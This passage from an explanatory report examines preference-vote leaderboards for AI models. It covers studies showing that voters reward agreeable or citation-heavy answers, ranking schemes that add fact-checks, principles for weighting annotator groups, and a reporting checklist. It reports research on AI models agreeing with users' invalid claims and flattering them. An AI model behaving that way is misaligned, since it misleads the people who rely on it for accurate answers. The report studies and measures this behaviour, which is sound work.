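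Agreeing with a user isn't always flattery, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to separate the two cases. On Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a data set with annotators from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

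The contrast suggests that the choice of annotators matters, but the two data sets also differ in their prompts and instructions. The categories could also be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only about 100 comparisons, the 23.4-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, changed only the instructions given to a single model. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Yet in studies with 398 people, participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They had discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails, so they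 had little opportunity to benefit from its accuracy on factual questions. Deliberately flattering versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model.

### Votes as evidence of correctness

People often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and few will check. *Search Arena* (2025) found that voters preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations (coefficient of 0.27) helped almost as much as ones that supported the claims (0.29).

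Specialists are more careful about citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that researchers using a similar site for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people judging answers to research questions penalised citations that didn't match the reference list. But anyone can spot such a mismatch on the page, while checking whether a real source supports a claim requires reading it.

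*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a small fact-check of rated conversations. Nine of the 12 responses with factual claims contained at least one error, and two users chose the response with the most errors. Another user dismissed accurate responses about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

Arena measured the problem on a much larger scale in July 2026. It extracted over 2 million checkable claims from answers and used AI search agents to estimate how likely each was to be true. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of claims were true and answers averaged five claims each. If every answer had five claims and errors were independent, about half of answers would contain at least one false claim. Across models, preference scores correlated positively but weakly with factual accuracy.

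Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two. It chooses the scores that minimise

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}},$$

where $L_{\text{votes}}$ measures how badly the scores fit people's votes and $L_{\text{facts}}$ how badly they fit the fact-checks. The default weight $w$ is 25%. Most of the top models by votes lose points as $w$ rises.

The combined score still lets a model's popularity offset its errors, and averaging the claims in an answer gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong drug dose. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that factual accuracy should be a minimum requirement that developers check against reality, not people's approval. Votes alone aren't sufficient evidence of accuracy or safety, so an organisation choosing a model can first exclude those that fail its tests for either, then use votes to choose among the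 rest.

### Whose votes should count, and how much

Khalaf and colleagues point out that a single leaderboard score gives a weight to each kind of user and task, even if nobody chose those weights.

Suppose the 3,000 votes in the two-group example come from 300 people in group 1, who cast 1,200, and 600 people in group 2, who cast 1,800. Suppose also that group 1 makes up 43% of the country's adults, and that frequent voters in each group have the same preferences as the rest of their group.

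| What counts equally, or comes first | Weight of group 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each vote | 40% | Cycle, with C first by average win rate |
| Each annotator | 33% | C beats both rivals |
| Each group | 50% | A beats both rivals |
| Each adult, using census weights | 43% | Cycle, with A first by average win rate |
| The worst-off group | Not fixed | A, if everyone must use one model |

Weighting every vote equally makes sense when each vote stands for one use of a product. Someone who uses a model every day has more at stake than someone who tries it once, and a company may want to satisfy people in as many conversations as possible. Equal weighting is also the only option when votes have no annotator identifiers or group labels.

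Giving each annotator equal weight follows the democratic principle that people's preferences shouldn't count for more because they have more time to vote. But it can't correct for people who never took part.

Each group might deserve equal weight if an organisation owes them all the same quality of service, as a government with two official languages owes the speakers of each. But splitting group 2 into two groups with identical preferences would cut group 1's weight from a half to a third, and C would replace A as the winner.

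Census weights suit claims about a whole country. They come from outside the study, so recruiting more people from one group doesn't increase that group's influence. However, they include adults who never use AI.

Protecting the worst-off group is most defensible when people can't switch to another model and bad service could do serious harm, for example in a public benefits office. In the two-group example, this means choosing A, although C wins 90% of the larger group's votes against A. If the office could run both models, it could use a robust lottery or let people choose.

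Local stability, which Haghtalab and colleagues defend, is a compromise that protects only large groups.

Statistical analysis can't show which of these principles is right. The organisation should choose one before it sees the votes, explain its choice, and also publish the results that the other principles would give.

### A reporting checklist

The last column shows the checklist filled in for the two-group example, assuming that a company collected the 3,000 votes to learn what its own users prefer, and that votes from one person are no more alike than votes from different people in the same group.

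| Item | What to report | Two-group example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom the result represents, and the source of the group shares | The company's users: 40% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, from account records |
| Annotators | How many people voted, how they joined and how often they voted | 900 randomly invited users: 300 in group 1 with 4 votes each, 600 in group 2 with 3 votes each |
| Groups | How the analyst defined them, and when | Two types of account, chosen before voting began |
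| Comparisons | Models, prompts, dates, pairing method and treatment of ties | A, B and C; users' own prompts over four weeks; random pairs; no ties allowed |
| Votes per group and pair | A count for every cell, including small ones | 400 from group 1 and 600 from group 2 on each pair |
| Group results | Wins and losses on each pair | Group 1: A–B 380–20, B–C 380–20, A–C 399–1. Group 2: A–B 150–450, B–C 150–450, A–C 60–540 |
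| Combined result | The same counts after any weighting | A–B 530–470, B–C 530–470, A–C 459–541; no weighting needed, because the votes match the users |
| Cycle test | Whether scores fit, and whether the majorities form a cycle | Loop sum 0.405, standard error 0.11, so no scores fit (p < 0.001). All three majorities exceed 50% (largest one-sided p = 0.03) |
| Test within groups | Whether the misfit disappears | Loop sums −0.1 (standard error 1.0) in group 1 and 0.0 (0.2) in group 2, so no sign of misfit, but group 1's result is imprecise |
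| Rule used | Whose votes count, how the analyst combined them, and why | Each user counts equally, because the company wants to serve all its users. Models in a cycle share a tier, so A, B and C are all in the first tier |
| Stability | Effects of resampling, other weights, other annotators and other models | The cycle appears in 99% of resamples. C wins if group 1's share falls below 35.7%, and A wins if it rises above 44.6%. No second annotator pool tested |
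| Accuracy and safety | Results of separate tests | Not tested, so the votes support no claim about either |
| Data | What other researchers can check | Every vote, with its group label and a random code for the annotator |
| Conclusion | The claim that the results support | Users have no single favourite. Group 1 prefers A and group 2 prefers C, so the company should offer both if it can |
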